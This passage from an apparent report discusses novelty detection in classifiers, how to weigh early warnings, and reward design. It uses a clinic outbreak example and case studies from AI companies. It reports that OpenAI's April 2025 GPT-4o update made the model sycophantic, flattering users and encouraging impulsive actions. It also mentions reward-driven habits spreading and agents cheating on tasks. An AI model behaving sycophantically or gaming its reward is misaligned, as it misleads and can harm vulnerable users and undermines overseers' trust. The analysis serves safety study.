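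Using uncertainty about the label as a sign of novelty causes errors in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may reasonably be uncertain which label to assign, even though such photographs are common in its training data. The AUROC for telling these photographs from new categories was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks assigned high confidence to pictures of striped textures that fitted none of their categories, and detection of these pictures was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three collections of new images, a maximum-softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of new ones.

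Some of these apparent misses may be correct answers, because some test images belong to ImageNet's categories. This overlap cannot explain the misses involving dogs. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit that found overlap in 20% of the images in Textures, one of the three collections, and 59.5% of those in Places, another popular test collection.

### Why common remedies leave the mismatch

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Designers hope its members will disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. After a million influenza patients, five triage models may all agree that a patient with the new illness has influenza. Li and colleagues showed this effect with a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, which became worse at detecting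 new images as its training set grew.

That experiment kept the features fixed and varied only the final layer. Separately trained networks can learn different features, so they have more ways to disagree. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that ensembles need members with different representations, because uncertainty about how to use one set of features is likely to help only a little.

Outlier exposure is a more direct remedy. Designers train the classifier on extra, unrelated images and penalise it for being confident about them. Wang and colleagues found that this gave almost perfect detection on standard small benchmarks but worked less well on larger ones. They attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the training and test outliers.

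Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure helped with most new categories but not with handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, because the classifier had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of inputs. This is a drawback because designers usually want a classifier to cope with differences such as a blurry photograph or a new hospital's equipment, not flag them.

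Adding a category for "anything else" has a similar weakness. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the known categories were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of "anything else" were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. If the clinics trained their "something else" category on past outbreaks of food poisoning, they might catch the next stomach illness but miss a new illness that resembles influenza.

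Larger models trained on more data do better but still mistake many new images for familiar ones. With a maximum-logit threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, ResNet-50 also accepted 80% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new categories similar to the known ones. ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a far larger model pretrained on internet images, accepted 45%. Even for that model, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95.

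### Why an unusual input can have a high likelihood

Generative models, which estimate how probable an input is instead of choosing a label, can also miss novelty because they can give new data higher likelihood than familiar data. In the best-known example, a model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gives higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concludes that likelihoods alone cannot identify the training data or inputs like it, and suggests that the models it tested had captured low-level statistics instead of meaning.

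Likelihood can be misleading even when the model is exactly right. Li and colleagues give the example of points drawn from a standard normal distribution in many dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but almost all points lie about √*d* from it, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions that distance is 100, so a point at the centre would be extremely unusual and yet have the highest likelihood.

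In a second, one-dimensional example, familiar values have a mean of 0 and new values a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and +2 the same novelty score, even though new values are much more likely to be near +2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Ranking values from low to high describes the familiar data very poorly, but has a higher AUROC of 0.92.

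A detector needs the ratio *p*(*x*|new)/*p*(*x*), but the numerator describes things nobody has seen. Without that description, a detector can mistake rare but known cases for the newest ones. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread evenly over 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds would treat every dog as far more unusual than every cat. Similarly, a clinic detector based on likelihood could fill a doctor's list with rare illnesses that are already in the textbooks.

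### What theory says about learning to detect novelty

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study whether any algorithm could reliably learn from familiar data to detect novelty. They use the theory of probably approximately correct learning, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will almost always come close to the best possible rule, whichever of the allowed distributions the data come from. They derive a condition that any learnable version of the task must satisfy, and prove that the task is not learnable in several settings.

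Suppose 10% of influenza patients have a certain rash, and a new illness either always causes that rash or never does. Clinics' past records would be the same either way, so an algorithm trained on them would produce the same detector. Flagging the rash would catch every patient with the new illness in the first case and only waste doctors' time in the second.

The impossibility results do not rule out useful detectors. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the results' conditions may not hold in practice. If the known and new illnesses never produced the same chart, for instance, the dilemma about the rash would not arise. Fang and colleagues also provide theoretical support for some existing methods.

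Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection works reasonably well in practice, although the theory is very pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly means that the same number of examples is enough for every allowed case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the number depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This makes the theory fit practice better, but a clinic manager would still not know how many examples their clinics need.

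### Near and far novelty

Detectors are generally much better at finding new things that are very different from the known categories. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, measured this using photographs of 10,000 species. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. They grouped the remaining species by the number of steps up the tree of life to an ancestor shared with a known species. A species one step away is in the same genus as a known species, while those seven steps away from the known birds include plants and fungi.

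For new species one step away, maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. The AUROC rose with distance, except for a dip at the seventh step. To explain the dip, Lang and colleagues suggest that plants may look familiar to the network because they often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs. If so, the network had learned something about plants without having labels for them, which made them harder to detect as new.

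COSTARR shows a similar difference between tests. With Hiera-H, its AUROC was 0.907 on NINCO and 0.973 on photographs of plants, which are much easier to tell from the ImageNet categories. But a network may not easily separate images from its training categories even when they look very different to a person, as the striped textures show.

A detector tuned for near novelty may be worse at far novelty. Lang and colleagues trained some networks to identify species while discouraging features that only indicate a species' genus, family or order. For birds, this raised the one-step AUROC from 0.680 to 0.699 but reduced performance on more distant species. Among the novelty scores, maximum logit worked best up to the sixth step, and disagreement within an ensemble worked best at the seventh.

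For early detection, near novelty is more worrying. Doctors would probably notice a patient whose symptoms resembled nothing they knew, even without software, but the new illness can spread for weeks because it looks like influenza. If the detector had an AUROC of 0.68 for that illness and flagged 500 ordinary patients a week, it would catch only about one in six patients with the new illness.

### Whether broad training changes the picture

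Training a network on more categories than it needs can make it much better at detecting novelty. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 categories and another on the same 10 plus 80 others, then tested both on 10 categories absent from both training sets. The AUROC was 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for the second, even though the detector used only the logits of the original 10 categories. The second network had evidently learned more useful features from the extra categories.

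Finer labels helped in a similar way. Lang and colleagues found that networks trained to name species detected new birds better than networks trained only to name the genus, family or order, even when the new birds came from a different family. The clinics might therefore get a better detector by training it to distinguish subtypes of influenza and other illnesses, even if the managers only needed the 50 broad diagnoses.

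Pretraining on huge collections takes this approach further, but tests can exaggerate its benefits. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that the best of those whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. But ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, so the pretraining data already included these categories, even though the final classifier did not. Pretraining data will not include an illness that no doctor has described, although it will include the individual symptoms.

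Detectors built on general-purpose models can also perform poorly on specialised data. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three detectors based on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on industrial photographs of almonds. They generally did worse than specialised detectors, and CLIP was also worse at sorting the known categories. *ICONIC-444* concludes that such models cannot work in every field, because their pretraining does not cover some of them. The test used a small version of a 2021 model on a single task, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable image-and-language models of 2026.

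The evidence from text is also old, since Li and colleagues used BART, a language model from 2019, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted at least 95% of pairs adapted from image captions, which is no better than guessing. But the captions task uses the same three labels as the training task, so there is little reason to expect low confidence from a model that can still answer correctly. The same threshold accepted 83% to 88% of pairs drawn from Wikipedia questions according to the paper's detailed results, but over 92% according to its main text.

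A modern language model can answer without choosing from a fixed list. Given a patient's chart, it could write that the symptoms fit no illness it can identify, or look up similar cases if it can work as an agent with access to the records. Experiments on classifiers cannot show how often it would do either unprompted, or how many patients with ordinary illnesses it would describe as mysterious.

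### When familiar inputs become more common

Even with better features, a single-input detector cannot detect a change in how often familiar inputs arrive. Its score for a chart depends only on that chart and the training data, not on the other charts from the same week. When five patients with the rare symptom combination arrive in one week, each gets the score a patient with those symptoms would have had a year earlier. If the combination scores as familiar, the detector flags none of the five. A curiosity bonus for unfamiliar observations has the same limitation.

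If the detector scores the combination as unusual, it flags all five patients, including the one who does not have the new illness. It would also have flagged one such patient in nearly every ordinary week. A doctor who looked at each flagged chart separately would have no reason to treat this week's charts differently.

The managers could instead count the patients flagged each week and look for a rise. Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 0.90 for the new illness and normally flags 500 patients a week, with a standard deviation of about 22. The expected count would first rise more than three standard deviations above normal in week 6, a week later than with a plain count of influenza-like visits and four weeks later than with a search through counts of rare combinations.

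## What happens to a warning when the metrics look good

The clinic managers could get an alarm about the new illness in week 2 by searching thousands of symptom counts. Their own score, the share of correct diagnoses, is still about 89.9% that week, so it gives them no reason to take the alarm seriously. They would have to decide whether to follow it up anyway.

### When an inquiry is worth its cost

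An inquiry is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the warning is real, *L* is the loss the inquiry would avoid if the warning is real, and *c* is the cost of the inquiry.

With the alarm set at eight cases, chance produces a false alarm roughly every ten weeks, or about 53 times in ten years. If a new illness appears once in ten years and triggers the alarm, one alarm in 54 is real. Investigating every alarm is therefore justified only if detecting the illness early is worth more than about 54 inquiries.

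*L* includes only the harm that managers avoid by acting now instead of when they would have found out anyway. The count of influenza-like visits would alert them in week 5. If they need four weeks after an alarm to stop new cases, starting in week 2 limits the outbreak to 252 cases, compared with 2,044 if they start in week 5. If 2% of patients die, the earlier start saves about 36 lives, or about two lives for every three inquiries.

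The managers could also wait a week. If the alarm was due to chance, the count will probably fall back to about one, whereas the new illness would raise it to about 17. Waiting takes no staff time, but if the illness is real, the outbreak reaches 508 cases and about five more people die. Compared with waiting, immediate inquiries save only about one life for every ten or eleven alarms.

A short first check reduces the time spent on false alarms. If a full inquiry takes 20 hours, investigating 54 alarms takes 1,080 hours. If an hour of chart review per alarm can rule out nine in ten false alarms, the total falls to about 180 hours. The time saved is worthwhile only if the review rarely dismisses a real illness.

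*L* is zero under the clinics' score because the new illness is not on the list of diagnoses, and an inquiry takes staff away from work that raises the score. A system that maximised this score would not investigate even if the warning were certain to be real, so a better detector would not change its behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update

Organisations are rarely this single-minded, but they can still let good metrics outweigh a warning. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update and why it went ahead with the release.

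OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several signals to reward good answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

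Evidence from another company's chatbot supports this explanation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on prepared tests, and the results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it.

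The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well in a test that uses the same kind of ratings.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, and some of them said it "felt" slightly off. The company weighed these impressions against the update's good results and chose to launch. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

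OpenAI later said the launch was the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

The company said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. This growth was itself an early-stage development, and it made sycophancy more dangerous. Bad advice about a relationship can do more harm than undeserved praise for an essay, but a thumbs-up counts the same in both cases.

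### Was it reasonable to trust the numbers?

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, sympathises with OpenAI's dilemma, because models often seem odd in ways that testers struggle to describe, and relying on such impressions feels risky. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and most of them looked good. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is more critical. He thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the testers.

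Under the decision rule, knowing how often testers' unease proves justified would settle this disagreement, but OpenAI has not published that figure. If testers feel uneasy about most updates and most turn out well, *p* is low. Even a low *p* can justify a cheap inquiry. OpenAI could have tested the model specifically for sycophancy before deciding whether to delay the launch, and such a test would probably have cost much less than a long delay.

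How specific the warning was also matters. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a different account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had reported that the new version felt off. Three employees said the team had also set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than a feeling that something was off.

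In OpenAI's defence, it found and reversed the fault within days. When a company can undo a mistake quickly, launching a product and watching the results may be a reasonable way to test it. But this fault was easy to notice because it affected many users at once and some of them complained loudly. A fault that seriously affected only a few vulnerable people might not have been noticed so quickly.

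Part of the problem also seems to have begun before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, weeks before the update, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Chief executive Sam Altman asked colleagues to investigate, but the company's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

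OpenAI restored a version from late March, and Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases were reason to investigate the danger, but they do not establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

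Some OpenAI staff had expected this kind of trouble. In 2020, they debated whether Replika, an app for creating AI companions that used OpenAI's technology, was making vulnerable people dependent. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the newspaper that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance in 2025, but that research was not part of the launch process.

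### When tests are too noisy

The tests in the GPT-4o case measured the wrong thing, but even tests that measure roughly the right thing can be too noisy to show a small fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three technical faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests started going to the wrong servers. Users soon complained, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback.

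Suppose 10% of answers are normally poor and the wrong servers doubled this to 20%. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall share of poor answers from 10% to 10.08%. Engineers would have to grade about 1.3 million answers before that rise reached three standard deviations. If they knew which answers came from the wrong servers, grading about 80 of them and comparing the result with the usual 10% would be enough.

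Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first fault much worse, and in the worst hour on 31 August that fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By late August, the complaints had become persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first fault began.

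Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Because the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems, the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. The following spring, it had similar trouble with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

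| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| A fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Some employees were using a different version of the tool from the public one. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic ran those tests while investigating the earlier complaints, which probably explains why it reversed the instruction so quickly.

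The first change, which reduced how much the model reasoned, was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning made the model slightly less capable but much faster, and the company judged this a good trade. Many users disagreed. Better tests alone would not have prevented the decision, because Anthropic already knew about the loss of capability but gave it less weight than users did.

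These are the companies' own accounts, and they cover only faults that someone eventually found. They still show that users' complaints can contain evidence that the tests lack, even when the complaints are vague or contradict each other.

### An odd habit that seemed harmless

Investigating a small signal does not guarantee a response. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in the check. They found that its use had risen by 175% since the model's launch, but the increase did not seem especially alarming.

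The habit grew in later models. After GPT-5.4, a second investigation found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI found that a reward designed to encourage the personality usually favoured answers with creature words. The habit had then spread to answers without that personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had started training GPT-5.5, which also picked up the habit.

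Not acting on the goblin metaphors in November was defensible if the only harm was some silly writing. But the same kind of fault, a reward affecting behaviour outside its intended setting, could also spread a harmful habit. When the cause of an anomaly is unknown, a fair estimate of *L* includes the other damage that cause might do.

### Disease surveillance without a fixed list

Public health agencies dealt with unexpected signals long before AI companies did. Their usual method, indicator-based surveillance, counts cases of diseases and symptoms chosen in advance. Event-based surveillance adds less structured information, such as rumours, news stories and reports from health workers or the public about unusual deaths.

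A well-known example comes from the beginning of the AIDS epidemic. *In Memoriam* (Schultz and Bloch, 2016) tells the story of Sandy Ford, who handled doctors' requests for rare drugs at the CDC. One of them, pentamidine, treated *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which mainly affected infants and children with weak immune systems and adults taking immunosuppressants.

In early 1981, Ford noticed more requests to treat adult men. A New York doctor then asked for a second course because the first had not worked, which had never happened before. Two weeks later, another New York doctor told Ford about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer. She learned that all the men were gay and told her supervisor about the cluster.

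On 5 June 1981, the CDC described five cases of the pneumonia among gay men in Los Angeles. *Reflections on 30 Years of AIDS* (De Cock, Jaffe and Curran, 2011) identifies this report as the first documentation of what became known as AIDS. Ford's part in the discovery is hard to measure because her cluster came from New York and doctors at major hospitals were noticing similar patients at the same time. Her records still show how useful data collected for another purpose can be. Requests for a rare drug were so few that a handful of unusual ones stood out, and she knew what an ordinary request looked like.

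Modern systems make this kind of alertness routine. *Developing monitoring and evaluation tools for event-based surveillance* describes how village health workers in Vietnam report signals to a local health centre, which screens out irrelevant ones. District staff then check whether the event is real, and provincial staff assess its risk. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* reports that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières collected both kinds of data at 15 mobile clinics in Ethiopia's Doolo zone. The charity also collected community reports from 17 other places, which could reveal illness among people who never reached those clinics.

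*Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018* (Beebeejaun, Elston and colleagues, 2021) shows how much work such a system can involve. Nigeria's system uses a call centre, manual news searches and a program that searches the internet. Over ten months, it collected 43,631 raw signals, about 144 a day. Of the ten-month total, staff passed 138 to senior officers and recorded 63 as real events, including 25 outbreaks of Lassa fever and 13 of cholera.

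That is 693 raw signals for each confirmed event, compared with the clinics' 54 alarms for each real illness. Nigeria could manage this many because staff discarded almost all of them after a first look, and nearly half of those they passed on proved real. Where Beebeejaun and colleagues could trace the dates, the median time between detecting a signal and passing it on was one day.

The call centre may have been especially valuable. By one count, 61 of the 138 escalated signals came from it and 60 from the internet program, although over 20 months the call centre logged only 92 signals and the program almost 70,000. The comparison is uncertain because Beebeejaun and colleagues also report that the escalation logs contained no signals from the call centre.

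The system also had serious gaps. The internet program used keywords for 41 diseases that doctors must report, so it could easily miss an illness that nobody had named. It recorded nothing from two states in 20 months, probably because of a fault in its search settings. Only 4 of the 72 follow-ups in the surveillance team's logs also appeared in the senior officers' records, and staff did not consistently hear what happened to the signals they passed on. Interviewees described several outbreaks that the system had detected early, but the evaluation did not measure how many it missed.

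### Finding patterns in AI use

AI companies can search conversations for unexpected patterns in a similar way. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private details.
2. The program groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a description.
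4. The program arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

Clio sorts conversations into groups that nobody has to choose in advance. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, it assigned them to the correct broad categories 94% of the time. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so regular searches are affordable.

Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable, but Anthropic found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its automated safety filters, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons. After launching a version of Claude that could operate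 a computer, Anthropic used Clio to look for unforeseen problems.

Small patterns are harder to find because Clio, to protect privacy, normally deletes groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. If the clinics ran a similar tool on each week's charts with that minimum, the new illness could not appear until week 5, when it causes 64 cases. Even then, it would appear only if the summaries mentioned the rare symptoms and the program did not put these patients in the influenza group.

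Anthropic removes the minimum size when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and restricts access to the results. But Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is still not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. Clio also analyses only conversations, so it does not show what people do afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues ran Clio on 1.5 million conversations to study Claude's influence on users. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which can still mean hundreds of examples in a sample that large. In separate user feedback data, moderate or severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear, partly because the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed.

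However, Sharma and colleagues defined these risks before they searched for them. Their study therefore shows that Clio can help measure a rare problem someone has already thought of, which is easier than discovering a new one.

*Hodoscope* (2026) proposes a way to search without such definitions. The tool compares groups of AI agents and shows a person which behaviours are unusually common in one group. For example, comparing a model trained by reinforcement learning with a weaker model without that training could reveal a new way of cheating on tasks. OpenAI made a similar comparison by hand when it found that goblins were concentrated in one personality.

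This method can detect a behaviour that is uncommon or looks ordinary by itself, but only if the behaviour is rarer in the comparison group. If both models cheat equally often, comparing them won't reveal the cheating. Comparing the clinics' charts from this week with last year's would be much like searching the counts of rare combinations, so it would also produce false alarms that someone had to sort.

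## Whether broader or multiple objectives reduce the problem

An inquiry into the new illness adds nothing to the clinics' score, because the illness is not on the list of diagnoses. The managers could add an objective, such as fewer deaths. They could also have several judges score the system, revise the objective as they learn more, or limit how strongly the system optimises it.

### Adding deaths to the score

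If the managers count deaths as well as correct diagnoses, the loss an early inquiry could prevent rises from zero to about 36 lives, so they have a reason to investigate the week 2 alarm.

Tracking deaths does little to help detect the illness early. Against the usual 20 deaths a week, the illness does not trigger an alarm until week 12, seven weeks later than in the count of influenza-like visits. Part of the delay arises because those who die do so three weeks after falling ill, and the rest because only 2% of patients die. It takes about 670 cases in one week to raise deaths by three standard deviations, but only 60 to raise influenza-like visits by as much. Weekly cases have to double about three and a half times to get from 60 to 670.

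Deaths are closer to what the managers care about than a count of visits is, but they come at the end of a long chain of events, so a target that better reflects the managers' goal can be slower to show a new development.

Combining the two measures can even delay an alarm. Suppose the managers take an equally weighted average of the diagnosis score and the number of deaths, each expressed in standard deviations from normal. In week 6, the diagnosis score is 3.8 standard deviations worse than normal, which is enough for an alarm on its own, but deaths are only 0.07 worse. The average is 2.7 of its own standard deviations worse than normal, which is too little for an alarm, so the alarm comes in week 7.

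The managers would do better to use deaths to judge how much a warning matters, and symptom counts to decide when to raise one.

### What each aggregation rule does with an unmeasured attribute

An aggregation rule turns several objectives into one decision. A weighted sum multiplies a plan's score on each objective by a weight and adds the results. A worst-score rule ranks plans by their lowest score. A threshold rule accepts any plan whose scores all reach a set minimum. A priority order compares plans on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties.

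Suppose clinic staff divide 10 hours among routine diagnosis, shortening waits and unusual cases. Managers score only the first two, and each score is the logarithm of the hours spent on that task.

| Rule | Routine diagnosis | Shorter waits | Odd cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (70% and 30%) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Worst score | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Priority order, diagnosis first | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds (4 hours and 3 hours) | At least 4 | At least 3 | 0 to 3 |

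None of the rules gives the staff a reason to study odd cases. If two plans differ only in something that none of the objectives measures, they have identical scores, so any rule that uses only the scores, however sophisticated, has to treat them alike.

Thresholds at least leave some time free. Once a curious doctor has spent the minimum time on the measured tasks, they can spend three hours on unusual cases without breaking the rule, although a system without that curiosity might spend those hours on anything. The difficulty is in setting the thresholds, because if the managers raise them to 6 and 4 hours, no spare time is left.

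The rules differ more when one objective responds to the new development. With 20 independent objectives in an equally weighted sum, a single score has to fall by about 13 of its own standard deviations to lower the total by three of the total's. A rule based on the worst score reacts much sooner. But with a limit of three standard deviations, it also raises a false alarm about every 37 weeks, compared with every 740 weeks for one objective. Raising the limit to about 3.8 standard deviations restores the 740-week rate.

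That drawback is small, so managers who track many objectives should generally watch them separately. When objectives are added into a single score, each new one also dilutes those already there, much as OpenAI believes the changes in its GPT-4o update weakened the main reward signal.

### One reward or several

Some researchers doubt that designers need to list many objectives. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single reward. Their best argument is that a rich environment makes many abilities useful for one goal. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the location. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, received a reward based only on the result of each game, but it discovered new opening sequences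 in Go and learned to balance considerations that earlier researchers had tried to specify one by one.

By the same reasoning, an agent rewarded for keeping patients alive over many years would benefit from noticing new illnesses, even if detection were not a separate goal. Silver and colleagues explicitly account for the resources needed to gather information, such as the energy an animal uses to turn its head to check for predators.

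The argument is weaker for rare events. Silver and colleagues expect a good agent to acquire the abilities it repeatedly needs in its environment. If a new illness appears only once in ten years, the agent has few chances to learn from one, and at an early stage the illness adds, on average, less than one death to the usual twenty. They also acknowledge that some knowledge has to come before experience, as when a newborn gazelle must run from a lion, and they do not guarantee how quickly agents learn. Simulated outbreaks could give the agent more experience, but someone would have to decide what the simulated illnesses look like.

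Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents should receive several rewards and keep them separate. One of their arguments is that combining rewards in a weighted sum can exclude a balanced plan, whatever the weights. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on routine diagnosis and early detection. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced plan gets 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more, so no weighted sum can select the balanced plan. A rule that picks the plan with the highest worst score would select it.

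This is a good objection to weighted sums but not to every single-number reward, because designers could use the lower of the two scores as the reward. Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent a strict priority order. That is true when scores can take any value, but designers can often approximate such an order. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, describes training search agents with a reward between 0 and 1 for the answer, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for finding relevant material. A completely correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, but a partly correct answer can outrank a better one, since 0.5 with the full bonus beats 0.7 without it. The researchers chose that weight after testing how several weights affected the ranking of saved attempts, including a main sample of 3,840.

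Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals is more important for early detection. An agent that receives separate rewards can learn about all of them, including any that currently have no weight, and adapt almost immediately when people change the weights. If the clinics' system had learned for years how its choices affect laboratory confirmation, the managers could make confirmation a priority without retraining it from scratch.

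Vamplew and colleagues also describe a cycle in which people review the agent's behaviour and adjust it. If the outcome is undesirable, they may be able to select a different policy without retraining. If the agent's estimates were wrong, it needs more training. If they discover a missing objective, they may have to change the system. In the clinics, detecting an unknown illness would be a missing objective, the slowest of the three problems to fix.

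Their agent should also refer a decision to a person, or shut down safely, when it is too uncertain about which trade-off people want. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The control system can refer the decision to a person because it correctly identifies the parrot as an animal. But a triage system that classifies the new patients as ordinary influenza cases would not detect an unfamiliar trade-off, so it would not refer the decision to anyone.

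Silver and colleagues ask whether one reward could produce intelligence, while Vamplew and colleagues also ask whether pursuing one reward would be safe. Neither a single reward nor a list of rewards will help with a new development if no reward in use responds while the development is small. Separate rewards can make it faster to change priorities, but only among attributes the list already covers.

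### Several judges of the same answer

Designers can also keep one aim and measure it several times. In an ensemble of reward models, each model scores a language model's answer, and an aggregation rule combines the scores. If one model scores an answer wrongly, the others may not make the same error.

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. Under a rule that compares mean scores, the first answer wins by 2 to 1.5 because of a single high score. Under the worst-score rule, which compares each answer's lowest score, the second wins by 1.5 to 1. The second also wins under an uncertainty-weighted rule that subtracts half the variance from the mean, because this reduces the first answer's score to zero. But if all five models mistakenly give the first answer a 6, all three rules select it.

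Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, which let them measure the "true" reward of any answer. They then trained five much smaller models on its preferences, and in some experiments reversed 25% of those preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five models differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data.

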